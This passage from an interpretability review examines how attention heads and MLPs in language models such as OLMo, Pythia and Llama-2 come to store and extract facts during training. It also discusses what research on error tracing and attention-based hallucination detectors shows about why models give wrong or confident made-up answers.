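OLMo-7B first ranked the right answer highest for 80% of the location-based facts after about 105 billion training tokens. It took about 293 billion tokens to reach that level for facts about people. Official language was the first relation to reach 100%, at 83 billion tokens.

For facts about people, the right name was usually among the ten most likely tokens well before it reached first place. Hakimi and colleagues infer that the model had already identified a set of candidates but had not yet learned to rank them. They suggest that ranking takes longer for people because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places.

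Their own word counts suggest a simpler reason: the model may have learned rare subjects later, as in the experiments with biographies. In the text they searched, the subjects and answers of the location-based facts appear about 92,000 times each on average, while those of the facts about people appear about 2,000 times. The names in the official-language facts are the most frequent, at about 190,000 times each.

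Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the model learned the athletes' sports quickly even though their names and sports are the least frequent in the location-based group. The 12 athletes have only four sports among them, so a model can often guess the right one without knowing much about the athlete.

### What an overlap of 0.2 means

Hakimi and colleagues measured turnover with the Jaccard overlap, the fraction of all heads in two sets that appear in both. For fact-answer heads, the overlap was only 0.2 even between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model. They treat this as a sign that heads change roles often.

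However, that checkpoint comes from step 200,000 of 651,581. More than two thirds of the training remained, or about 1.9 trillion tokens, so the figure does not show that fact-answer heads change rapidly at the end of training.

The transitions between successive checkpoints are better evidence of rapid change. Fact-answer heads kept their role only 48% of the time, became inactive 29% of the time, and became relation-answer heads 21% of the time. Relation-answer heads kept their role 72% of the time, and general heads 95%.

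If 48 of 100 fact-answer heads keep their role and 52 new ones replace the rest, the two sets share 48 of 152 heads, so the 48% corresponds to an overlap of 0.32. The overlap drops to about 0.3 within 21 billion tokens but is still 0.2 after a gap 90 times as long. Two random selections of 99 heads out of 1,024 would overlap by only about 0.05. These overlaps suggest that many heads switch in and out of the role quickly, while others keep it or return to it.

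Some of the quick switching may come from the threshold, since a head whose contribution is close to it can gain and lose its label without changing much. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, show this effect in a small recurrent network. Between two checkpoints, the smallest set of units that carried the answer shrank from four to three, only because the best set of three had just passed the required success rate of 90%. The network's accuracy was at or near 100% at both checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but this doesn't tell us how much each head changed.

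### Induction heads as a test case

Researchers have to ablate a head that loses its label to find out whether it has also stopped contributing. Xu (2026) did this for induction heads in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. Induction heads continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. If a passage contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head at the second "B" attends to the earlier "C" and makes the model more likely to predict "C" next.

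Induction heads copy from the prompt, so they can't supply a fact stored only in the weights. If the prompt already contains "The official language of France is French", an induction head can help the model repeat "French" even if the model never learned the fact. It would help the model repeat "Italian" just as well if the prompt contained that word instead. If the prompt is only "The official language of France is", there is no earlier answer to copy.

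We therefore cannot use the appearance of induction heads to determine when a model begins to recall facts. These heads are still a useful test case for turnover because researchers can detect them with random tokens, regardless of what the model knows.

Induction heads also form early in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that this happens in models of every size with at least two layers and multiple heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that in the original study by Olsson and colleagues, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, having seen a sequence earlier in the text did not help the models predict it when it appeared again.

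Xu examined three models with about 1 billion active parameters at up to ten checkpoints each. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave at least 50 times as much attention to the token it should copy as to a typical other token.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
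| Tokens in the whole training run | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Three or more induction heads by | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Overlap of first and final induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

OLMoE's heads could have formed before its first public checkpoint, which is at 20 billion tokens. The overlaps have different causes. In OLMo 1B, new heads joined and none dropped out, while in the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern. One OLMoE head gave the right token 156 times as much attention as other tokens at the first checkpoint, but no more than other tokens at the end.

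The ablations showed that such a change can mean two different things. In Pythia 1B, some heads faded after they formed. Removing them at the checkpoint where they formed lowered accuracy on the copying task by about 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made almost no difference. By then they had become attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains.

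Removing the faded head in OLMoE at the end of training still lowered the model's accuracy on this test by 3.1 points, a large share of its total of about 5%. By then, the head attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is also a step in induction. It had taken on a different role in the same circuit, one that Xu's test for induction heads could not detect.

The same could be true of some heads in OLMo-7B. Hakimi and colleagues did not ablate the heads that changed roles, so a former fact-answer head may have stopped contributing to recall, or it may still contribute at another step or below the threshold. Their turnover figures are best read as changes in which heads contribute most.

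Some circuits change less. Xu also tested a model with 124 million parameters whose developer switched its training data from one collection of English web text to another. The model had the same five induction heads before and after the switch, an overlap of 1.0. Training on the second collection lasted only about half a billion tokens, so replacing such heads may take more training or a bigger change in the data.

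Retrieval heads, which find and copy information from the prompt, appear much later than induction heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracks their number across 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The number rose abruptly within that range, though the timing may depend on the data and settings of this single training run.

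### Different heads, the same algorithm

The attention heads in a circuit can change during training while the circuit keeps working in the same way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, following Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

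They used four tasks. In the name task, which Miller and colleagues also used, a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model has to continue it with "Mary". In the other three, the model has to choose a year later than the one in the prompt, a pronoun that fits a name, or a verb form that agrees with its subject.

These tasks don't test recall of facts about a particular subject. The pronoun task comes closest, because the model must have stored that Paul is usually a man's name. In the task with John and Mary, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to select and copy it.

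Pythia-160M learned this task with the help of name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance did not fall. The main head for continuing a series, such as predicting "Friday" after "Thursday", also weakened late in training, while a head in another layer became stronger.

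To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps:

- Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
- Other heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- The name movers copy "Mary", while further heads lower the score of the repeated name.

At each checkpoint, they identified the heads for each step afresh and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" changed when they ablated them. They then divided this by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the same step:

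$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads for this step}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could affect it}}$$

Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. This is good evidence that the algorithm survived the replacement of individual heads, because the test uses interventions and allows different heads to fill the same role at different checkpoints. The researchers found broadly the same algorithm in all the models they tested, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

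Changes in the circuits as a whole were less regular. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the circuit for pronouns changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size also sometimes fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern.

Factual recall may not be equally stable. The rule for finding "Mary" is the same for every pair of names, so once a model has learned it, further training puts little pressure on the model to change it. But a model keeps learning new facts throughout training, and the heads that extract them may have to adapt to the information the MLPs add to each subject. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ for tasks with more possible solutions, and note that all their models come from one family.

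### The same model trained again

If the choice of heads is partly accidental, training the same model again from different random weights should produce induction heads in different positions. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three such runs had no induction heads in the same positions (an overlap of 0.00). When the runs began with the same weights, already trained on English text, the overlap was 0.83. A model's starting weights therefore seem to strongly influence which heads become induction heads.

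Position is a strict standard, because two models could have equivalent heads under different numbers. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention patterns instead. They trained 26 small designs repeatedly, most of them 50 times each and the largest, with 124 million parameters, five times. For a head h in one model, they searched the same layer of every other model for the head with the most similar patterns on 100 prompts, and averaged the results:

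$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j} \, \mathrm{sim}(h, j)$$

Here m is the model that contains h, N is the number of models, and j runs over the heads in that layer of model n. A score of 1 means that every other model has a head with the same patterns.

In one design with 8 layers, the average stability score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep designs. Longer prompts lowered the scores. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, raised the scores in deeper models with almost no effect on performance.

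In OLMo-7B, by contrast, heads in the middle layers changed roles less often than those in early and late layers. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. Chance may strongly influence how a model's middle heads develop, and those heads may then keep their roles for the rest of that training run.

Two heads can score as highly similar in Bali and colleagues' test without doing the same thing, because heads with the same attention pattern can copy different information. The researchers also compared the residual stream across models and found it considerably more stable than the attention heads that write to it. Models may therefore form similar internal representations even when their attention heads differ.

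He and colleagues used activation patching to compare retrained models. They patched sets of heads with activations from another prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. In one of ten training runs of the same language model, patching a single head was enough to switch the answer. Another run required five heads, although the two runs had similar accuracies of 99% and 97%.

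They also found small circuits in two finished models that recalled the tested facts with perfect accuracy. The smallest sufficient set contained two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in one with 3 billion. Hakimi and colleagues' count of 423 active heads is consistent with this, because they counted every head that made a sizeable contribution to any part of 160 sentences, whereas He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that could switch the answer.

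### What these studies can say about wrong answers

None of these studies traced a wrong answer through training to find its cause. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns without grading any answers. Xu graded models only on copying random tokens, and Tigges and colleagues tested tasks that most of their models learned to do well.

Hakimi and colleagues came closer, but they kept a fact only if the final model gave the right first token a probability above 75%, so every wrong answer in their data is one that OLMo-7B later corrected. There must have been many of these, since the model did not get all 14 official languages right until it had trained on 83 billion tokens. The researchers did not compare the heads active in wrong answers with those active in right ones.

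Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, provide the most direct link between attention during training and errors. They measured how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$D = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

where a_j is the weight on token j. With weights of about 0.83 on "France", 0.11 on "language" and 0.015 on each of four other tokens, D is about 0.30. If the head attended equally to all six tokens, D would be 0.83. The same quantity also measures how easily a change in the attention scores would alter the pattern, so a head with a high D is one that further training could still reshape easily.

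The researchers ran 1,000 trivia questions through five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. For each pair of successive checkpoints, they selected the 10% of questions where the probability of the right answer rose most. On these questions, attention became slightly more concentrated than on the middle 80%, with an average difference in D of 0.0035. On the 10% where the probability fell most, attention changed about as much as on the middle 80%.

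In finished models from other families, wrong answers tended to come with more diffuse attention. Given one right and one wrong answer, D averaged over all heads was higher for the wrong one about 74% of the time. This is useful for flagging doubtful answers, but a correlation averaged over every head does not show that diffuse attention caused the errors or which step of recall failed. The OLMo-2 checkpoint data also can't distinguish a model that forgot an answer from one in which a competing answer became stronger, because the researchers tracked only the probability of the right answer.

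Because of turnover among heads, an explanation of an error at one checkpoint may not hold at a later one. Suppose a model answers "Italian" when asked for the language of France after 400 billion tokens of training, and ablating two heads makes "French" the leading answer. Those heads are part of the explanation at that checkpoint. If the model still answers "Italian" at 800 billion tokens, different heads may be responsible, and removing the original two might no longer help. Researchers would have to repeat the search, as Tigges and colleagues did at each checkpoint.

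If the new search found different heads promoting "Italian", the original two would probably not be the root cause. The cause would more likely be something both sets of heads draw on, such as a false association in the MLPs or false statements in the training text.

The error might also disappear by the next checkpoint. In OLMo-7B, accuracy on facts about people fluctuated more between checkpoints than accuracy on location-based facts, so some wrong answers may be temporary even when the model has stored the right one. If the next checkpoint answers correctly, the model may have just learned the fact, or its heads may have begun to extract a fact it had already stored. To tell these apart, researchers could look for "French" in the enriched vector at "France" at both checkpoints, then copy the later heads' outputs into the earlier model to see whether they correct its answer.

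## Which step of recall fails

Recall has two main steps, subject enrichment and extraction, and a wrong answer can arise at either. Researchers have tried to identify which step fails in trained models by measuring what individual attention heads add to a wrong answer, by restoring internal vectors one at a time, and by testing whether attention predicts errors. Only restoring vectors changes the model's internal computation, so the other two methods can't establish a cause on their own.

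### The currency of Malaysia

Yao and colleagues examined a case where the model wrongly completed "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Under the logit lens, both words had gained strength before layer 15. The mover head L15H10 then extracted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" moved up the ranking again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to overtake "Malaysian".

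On this account, the model had stored the right answer but failed to extract it. Yao and colleagues add that a circuit can fail because it has no effective mover head. They suspect that the circuits for the right and wrong answers compete.

The Malaysia case is one example, so it doesn't show how often errors arise this way. The logit lens shows that L15H10 promotes "Malaysian", but this is weaker evidence than an ablation that the head causes the answer. If other components also promote the word, the model could give the same answer without this head. The answer may also be correct, because "Malaysian" could be the start of "Malaysian ringgit", and a test that checks only the first token can't distinguish that from a wrong answer.

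The same researchers came closer to showing a cause by producing an extraction error themselves. They edited a model's weights to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China. Before the edit, the model correctly named the official currency and the capital of Mugler's home country. Afterwards, it answered "China" to such questions. The mover head that had extracted the right answer now extracted "China", apparently because the edit had made this attribute so strong that it outweighed the others. An attribute that is too strong can therefore cause an extraction error, but a weight edit is an unusual way to create such an attribute, and ordinary training may rarely do so.

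### Sorting thousands of errors

In *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined thousands of wrong answers to find which step of recall failed. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of factual statements with the last part missing, such as "Toulouse is the twin city of". They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and counted an answer as wrong if it matched neither the dataset nor any answer listed in the database Wikidata. Llama-2 gave 6,097 wrong answers.

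Meng and colleagues had designed causal tracing for right answers: they spoiled the answer with noise and looked for vectors that brought it back. Yu and colleagues reversed the procedure. They first measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer o' to a right answer o:

$$y = \ln \frac{P(o')}{P(o)}$$

They then added noise to the first token of the subject, kept only noise samples that lowered y, and put back one vector at a time from the original run. The indirect effect of a vector is the amount by which it raises y again:

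$$\mathrm{IE} = y_{\text{restored}} - y_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose the model prefers "Paris" to "Atlanta" as the twin city of Toulouse, with y = 8. If noise lowers y to 3 and restoring one MLP output raises it to 4, that output has an effect of 1.

The largest effects came from MLPs in the lower layers at the subject and from attention heads and MLPs in the upper layers at the final position. For each wrong answer, Yu and colleagues compared the average effect in the lower half of the network with the average in the upper half. They call an error early-site if the lower half had the larger average, and late-site otherwise.

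They interpret an early-site error as a failure of enrichment, in which the lower MLPs supply too little information about the subject. In a late-site error, the lower MLPs supply useful information, but the upper layers select the wrong attribute. The two groups in Llama-2 differed in several ways:

| | Early-site errors | Late-site errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,945 (31.9%) | 4,152 (68.1%) |
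| Association of subject and right answer | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association of subject and wrong answer | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Share of noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 4.39 | 4.17 |

The association between two words is the inner product of their starting vectors. In late-site errors, the subject is strongly associated with the wrong answer, as Toulouse is with Paris. In early-site errors, the subject is only weakly associated with both the right and wrong answers. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "Mantecadas, that was created in" with "Japan" instead of "Spain".

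Adding noise to the subject's name put the right answer ahead in about half of the trials on late-site errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had probably already retrieved the right answer and was one step away from choosing it. A simpler explanation is that the noise, more than six times as strong as that of Meng and colleagues, weakened the association between that name and the wrong answer. A model that can no longer recognise Toulouse has little basis for favouring Paris or Atlanta. If the two words were otherwise about equally likely, each would come out ahead about half the time, whether or not the model had stored the right answer.

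The tracing results have a related weakness. On average, the noise lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3, so the wrong answer went from about 120,000 times as likely as the right one to about 10 times as likely. Recall therefore usually still fails in the noisy run. Restoring a vector shows that it carries the subject's influence towards the wrong answer, but not that the component producing it has malfunctioned, since a component could do its usual job on poor input.

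A second measure gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues took the dot product of each component's output with the unembedding vector of the right answer, which is close to applying the logit lens to that component. In late-site errors, the lower MLPs contributed about as much to the right answer as they did when the model answered correctly. In early-site errors, they contributed much less. The upper attention heads contributed much less to the right answer in both kinds of error than in correct answers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed similar patterns.

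This measure doesn't depend on noise, so its agreement with the tracing results makes the two-cause account more credible. But the measure is still correlational, and Yu and colleagues warn that such readings only approximate what a component encodes, particularly in early layers.

The shares of 32% and 68% are less certain than the distinction between the two kinds of error. The method gives every error one of the two labels, even if both steps failed or the two effects were almost equal. It also measures early effects at the subject's first token, although Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects at its last token. For subjects with several tokens, this could make the lower MLPs look less important and move errors into the late-site group.

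Some of the errors also have more to do with the prompt than with recall. GPT-2 XL completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", which is a sensible continuation, but the researchers counted it as an early-site error because the dataset's answer was "Ukraine".

On average, the model was also uncertain when it made an error in this dataset. An entropy of 4.17 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 65 tokens if the unit is nats, or 18 if it is bits. The researchers considered only capitalised words as answers and kept a prompt if one such word was among the 50 most likely tokens, so the "answer" may have ranked well below words such as "the". The split between the two causes could be quite different for confident errors.

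### The two causes during pretraining

Yu and colleagues also traced both kinds of error back through the training of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. They sorted the final model's wrong answers by the same method, then ran all the prompts through 32 of its 154 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the MLPs in the first 12 layers and the attention heads in the last 12 favoured the right answer.

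| Final model's answer | Lower MLPs during training | Upper attention heads during training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gradually came to favour the right answer over roughly the first half | Began to favour it at around checkpoint 70 |
| Late-site error | Developed much as for correct answers | Never came to favour it strongly |
| Early-site error | Came to lower its score | Never came to favour it strongly |

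The upper heads began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones only after the lower MLPs had largely stopped improving. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two steps of recall emerge one after the other, and that a model makes factual errors if either fails to develop.

This order seems to be the reverse of what Zucchet and colleagues found. In their models, heads learned to attend to a person's name before the model could recall facts about that person. But Zucchet and colleagues tested where heads attend, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the heads' output favours the right answer. Both results would fit a sequence in which heads first learn to find the subject, the MLPs then store facts about it, and the heads finally learn to extract the right ones. Neither study followed the whole sequence in one model.

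Part of the pattern in Pythia follows from how the researchers grouped the prompts, because if the final model answers a prompt correctly, some of its components must have come to favour the right answer. The grouping does not as easily explain why the lower MLPs develop similarly for correct answers and late-site errors. If the readings are reliable, the model had stored useful information about the subjects of the late-site errors by the middle of training, but its upper heads did not learn to use it in the second half.

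The curves are averages over many prompts, so they can't show whether storage preceded extraction for any single fact. The researchers also took readings at the earlier checkpoints without changing anything inside the model, so they did not test whether missing extraction causes the late-site errors.

### Attention as a warning sign

If heads fail to extract a fact because they attend too little to the subject, weak attention should predict errors. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *Attention Satisfies* (2023) on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name.

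When the models answered correctly, the attention heads generally brought a larger contribution from the constraint to the final position. The researchers used this to build a predictor called SAT Probe:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot A + b)$$

A contains each head's attention to the constraint, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. If the constraint has several tokens, A includes only the attention to the token that receives the most. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to answers they had already graded.

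SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and often slightly worse. Combining the two usually worked best. For the two smaller models, attention in the first half of the layers was enough to predict errors on most datasets, so a program could stop halfway through a run that was likely to fail.

The two predictors disagreed on some confident errors, in which the model gave a wrong answer high probability while its heads paid almost no attention to the constraint. We would expect this if the answer came mainly from the wording of the question. In other cases, the heads attended to the constraint and the model still failed, so weak attention can't explain every error.

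Weak attention may accompany an error without causing it. If the earlier layers have added little information about an obscure player, the key at the player's name may not match the queries of later heads. The weak attention would then result from failed enrichment, even though it appears at the extraction step.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They could predict players' popularity from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and the models answered more accurately about popular players. Popularity could therefore produce both strong attention and correct answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the attention without changing the subject's vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave steering a model in this way to future work.

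In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found another warning sign in how much each token of an answer attends to the token just before it. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B said that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, when the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where that attention dropped sharply.

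Their method, RAUQ, needs no graded answers. In each of the middle layers, it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence c for each token i of the answer:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Here p_i is the token's probability, a_i is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and α is 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. Suppose two successive tokens each have a probability of 0.9. If the head's attention from the second token to the first is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.61. If that attention falls to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.25, although the token's probability is unchanged.

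Across nine models and twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations, RAUQ performed best on average among the methods compared. The score measures how much withholding the most uncertain answers improves the average quality of the rest. For Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413, while a method that used only attention scored 0.144, even with heads selected in the same way. Much of RAUQ's success therefore depends on using the model's output probabilities and carrying uncertainty forward from one token to the next.

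RAUQ also reveals little about how a model extracts facts from a subject, because the selected heads attend to earlier tokens in the answer, while the subject is in the question. The first token of an answer has no earlier answer token to attend to, so its confidence is its probability. For the one-token answer "French", attention would not affect the confidence.

Most of the wrong answers to which RAUQ gave its highest certainty ratings were common misconceptions. If the model learned these falsehoods from its training text, every step of recall may have worked normally, with no sign of failure for RAUQ to detect.

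van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention differs from an even spread over all T available tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln T - H$$

H is the entropy of the attention pattern. With weights of about 0.83 on "France", 0.11 on "language" and 0.015 on each of four other tokens, the divergence is about 1.14. Perfectly even attention gives zero. Van Dijk averaged the value for each head over the answer and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The table gives the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing:

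| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The probe used a penalty that leaves only a small set of heads with any weight. It did not select the same head on all four datasets in any of the three models. Some heads may still be informative on all four, because the penalty tends to keep only one of several heads that carry similar information. On TriviaQA, the probe's score rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, when van Dijk removed the 50 most important heads from its input, so the warning sign is evidently spread over many heads.

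The test removed heads only from the probe's input. The model still used all 50 heads when it answered, so the test can't show whether any of them produced the errors. Van Dijk states that the study establishes no causal link.

A mechanism is also hard to infer from the direction of the effect. Van Dijk found extremely concentrated attention more often in wrong answers, while Ostmeier and colleagues found that wrong answers came with more diffuse attention on average. Both can be true, because a few heads may focus sharply while most spread their attention more widely, but then it would be too simple to say that the model answers wrongly because its attention is unfocused. Length may also contribute, since wrong answers tended to be longer and the divergence can reach higher values in longer texts.

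A probe that used only attention within the prompt still scored 0.77, so some of the signal was present before the model began its answer. Van Dijk suggests ambiguous or incomplete prompts as one reason. An unfamiliar subject could have the same effect, which would again suggest that the problem begins before extraction.

Even estimates of causal effects have so far predicted errors only moderately well. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the approximate indirect effects of GPT-2 XL's components. It recognised wrong answers with 70.7% accuracy on ParaRel, 69.8% on questions from Google searches and 60.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 50% for guessing. Integrated gradients, which involve no patching, reached 69.9%, 67.4% and 53.2% on the same datasets.

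### What helps a model correct an answer

To show that attention causes an error, researchers would have to change the attention and see the answer improve. The closest result comes from Yao and colleagues, who studied prompts that a model answered incorrectly until they added a worked example. For instance, they put the sentence "The comparative form of small is smaller" before a prompt asking for the comparative form of another adjective.

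With the example in place, the circuit contained several attention heads that had been absent before. These heads attended mainly to the example and behaved like induction heads. When the researchers ablated them, the probability of the right answer usually fell much further than when they ablated randomly chosen heads:

| Task | With the example (%) | New heads ablated (%) | Random heads ablated (%) |
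|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 62.2 | 32.6 | 58.2 |
| Sentiment of a word | 89.0 | 55.5 | 88.6 |
| Solid, liquid or gas | 78.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Gender of an occupation | 87.0 | 59.5 | 86.5 |
| Occupation of a person | 35.2 | 23.3 | 31.6 |

This is causal evidence that the new heads help produce the corrected answers. An example about "small" doesn't contain the comparative of another adjective, so the model must have had that knowledge in its weights and failed to use it. The example probably showed what kind of answer the prompt called for.

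The evidence is weaker for facts about individuals. Only the last task concerns particular people, and its right answer had a probability of just 35% even with the example. When a task has very few possible answers, an example may also help by showing what they are, which makes a guess more likely to be right. Because the experiment began with wrong answers, it can't show whether the same examples would make some right answers wrong.

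Yu and colleagues suggested that targeted weight edits and interventions on the components they had identified could be remedies. A later version of their study, retitled *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, adds a repair by fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples.

### What a model holds about invented people

Questions about invented people test failed enrichment more cleanly, because the model can't have stored any facts about them. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared the residual streams for real and invented people in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

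Applied to a single prompt, the logit lens often returns words that would fit almost any text, such as "not" and "more". Tuomi removes this common part by subtracting the vectors for two similar prompts before applying the unembedding matrix:

$$\Delta z = W_U (h_{\text{real}} - h_{\text{invented}})$$

Words with high positive values reflect what the real name contributes, and words with strongly negative values reflect what the invented name contributes.

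One pair of prompts was "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and a similar sentence about the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. Phi-2 gave specific answers to both, "Tesla coil" and "first practical electric motor". At layer 28, near the end of the network, Tesla's side of the difference included "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's contained only fragments of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". When Tuomi compared Marie Curie with the fictional Helena Brandström, the words were "radioactive" on Curie's side and "Brand" on Brandström's.

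The invented names had more tokens than the real ones, which could have distorted the comparison. Tuomi therefore repeated it with the invented name Halvard Kessler and real names with the same number of tokens. Tesla, Curie and Newton again produced related facts, while Kessler produced parts of the name and unrelated fragments.

For the people, the model's output already contained some sign that the answer might be wrong. The entropy of the next-token distribution was 1.5 to 2.5 for the real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 for the fictional ones. The first word about a fictional person was therefore closer to a guess than to a confident error, however specific the finished sentence sounded.

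Entropy was less useful for telling real mountains from invented ones. Phi-2 gave Mount Cook in New Zealand its real height of 3,724 metres and gave an invented Mount Silverhorn about 2,800 metres, with almost equal entropies of 2.14 and 2.36. The difference between the vectors still separated the two mountains. It yielded "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook, but only numbers such as "1100" and "1200" for Mount Silverhorn. The model had apparently produced a plausible height for Mount Silverhorn from what usually follows such a sentence.

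These readings come from the last token of the prompt, after extraction should have happened. For an invented person, there was no fact to extract. For a real subject, the same result could mean either that the earlier layers added nothing or that later heads failed to move the fact to the last token. To tell which, researchers would also have to read the subject's position. Tuomi did this for "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", and found words about places and about money at "Japan" itself.

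As with the ordinary logit lens, a word's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the vector doesn't encode it. Tuomi estimates that a word stands out in Phi-2 only if its direction accounts for at least 0.89% of the vector's squared length. In another test, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method found no clear food words at "dog" in "hot dog", but a classifier trained on the same model's vectors classified that "dog" as food with near certainty.

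The particular words also matter less than the distinction they mark. In five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights, the ten highest-ranked words for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08, although all five models made the distinction. Tuomi chose the published examples as the most illustrative of several hundred readings. Tuomi tested the "hot dog" circuit with activation patching but reports no patching for the invented people. The contrast between "alternating" and "Vog" is therefore consistent with enrichment having nothing to add, but it doesn't show which components supplied "electric motor".

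## Why a model answers about subjects it does not know

Phi-2 had stored nothing about the people Tuomi invented, yet it completed sentences about them with specific made-up details. A model could instead spread its probability over all plausible answers when given an unfamiliar name, as the models trained on biographies did during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether those models, after starting to learn about the people in their training data, still did this for people who were not in it.

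### Confident answers about absent people

The researchers set aside 16,000 invented people whose biographies never appeared in training and measured the loss on those people's attributes. The models cannot learn these attributes, so the best they can do on average is match the no-knowledge baseline. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on the training people fell below the baseline while the loss on the absent people rose above it. The models began to favour particular wrong values for the absent people at the same time as they began to recall correct values for the training people.

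The university attribute shows how confidence raises the loss. There are 200 equally common universities, so a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 200, or 5.30 nats. Suppose it instead gives one arbitrary university a probability of c and divides the rest evenly among the other 199. The arbitrary choice is right once in 200 times, so the average loss is

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{200}\ln c \;-\; \frac{199}{200}\ln\frac{1-c}{199}$$

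| Probability of the favoured university | Average loss for an absent person (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.005 (even spread) | 5.30 |
| 0.5 | 5.96 |
| 0.9 | 7.56 |
| 0.99 | 9.85 |

When the model has learned a person's university, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 results in a loss of 0.11 nats. This level of confidence therefore lowers the loss by 5.19 nats for a known person and raises it by 2.26 nats for an unknown one. A model that could not distinguish the two would still lower its average loss by being this confident, as long as it had learned the universities of more than about 30% of the people it was asked about.

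In this experiment, the share was far higher. After 2,500 of the 16,000 training steps, each of the 64,000 people had appeared about five times on average, so new names were very rare. From then on, training could almost never correct a confident prediction about a person the model had not seen before.

The recall circuit may explain why a model answers confidently about people it does not know. Once heads have learned to move information from a name to the final position, they do so for any name. The MLPs respond according to how closely a name matches their stored keys, and a new name may partly match the keys of people with similar names. To give a known person's university a probability of 0.9, the model must score it about 7.5 logits above each of the others. If a stranger's name matches the same key 60% as well, and the lead shrinks in proportion, that university still leads by 4.5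 logits. Its probability is then 0.31, which is 62 times what it would be if all the universities were equally likely.

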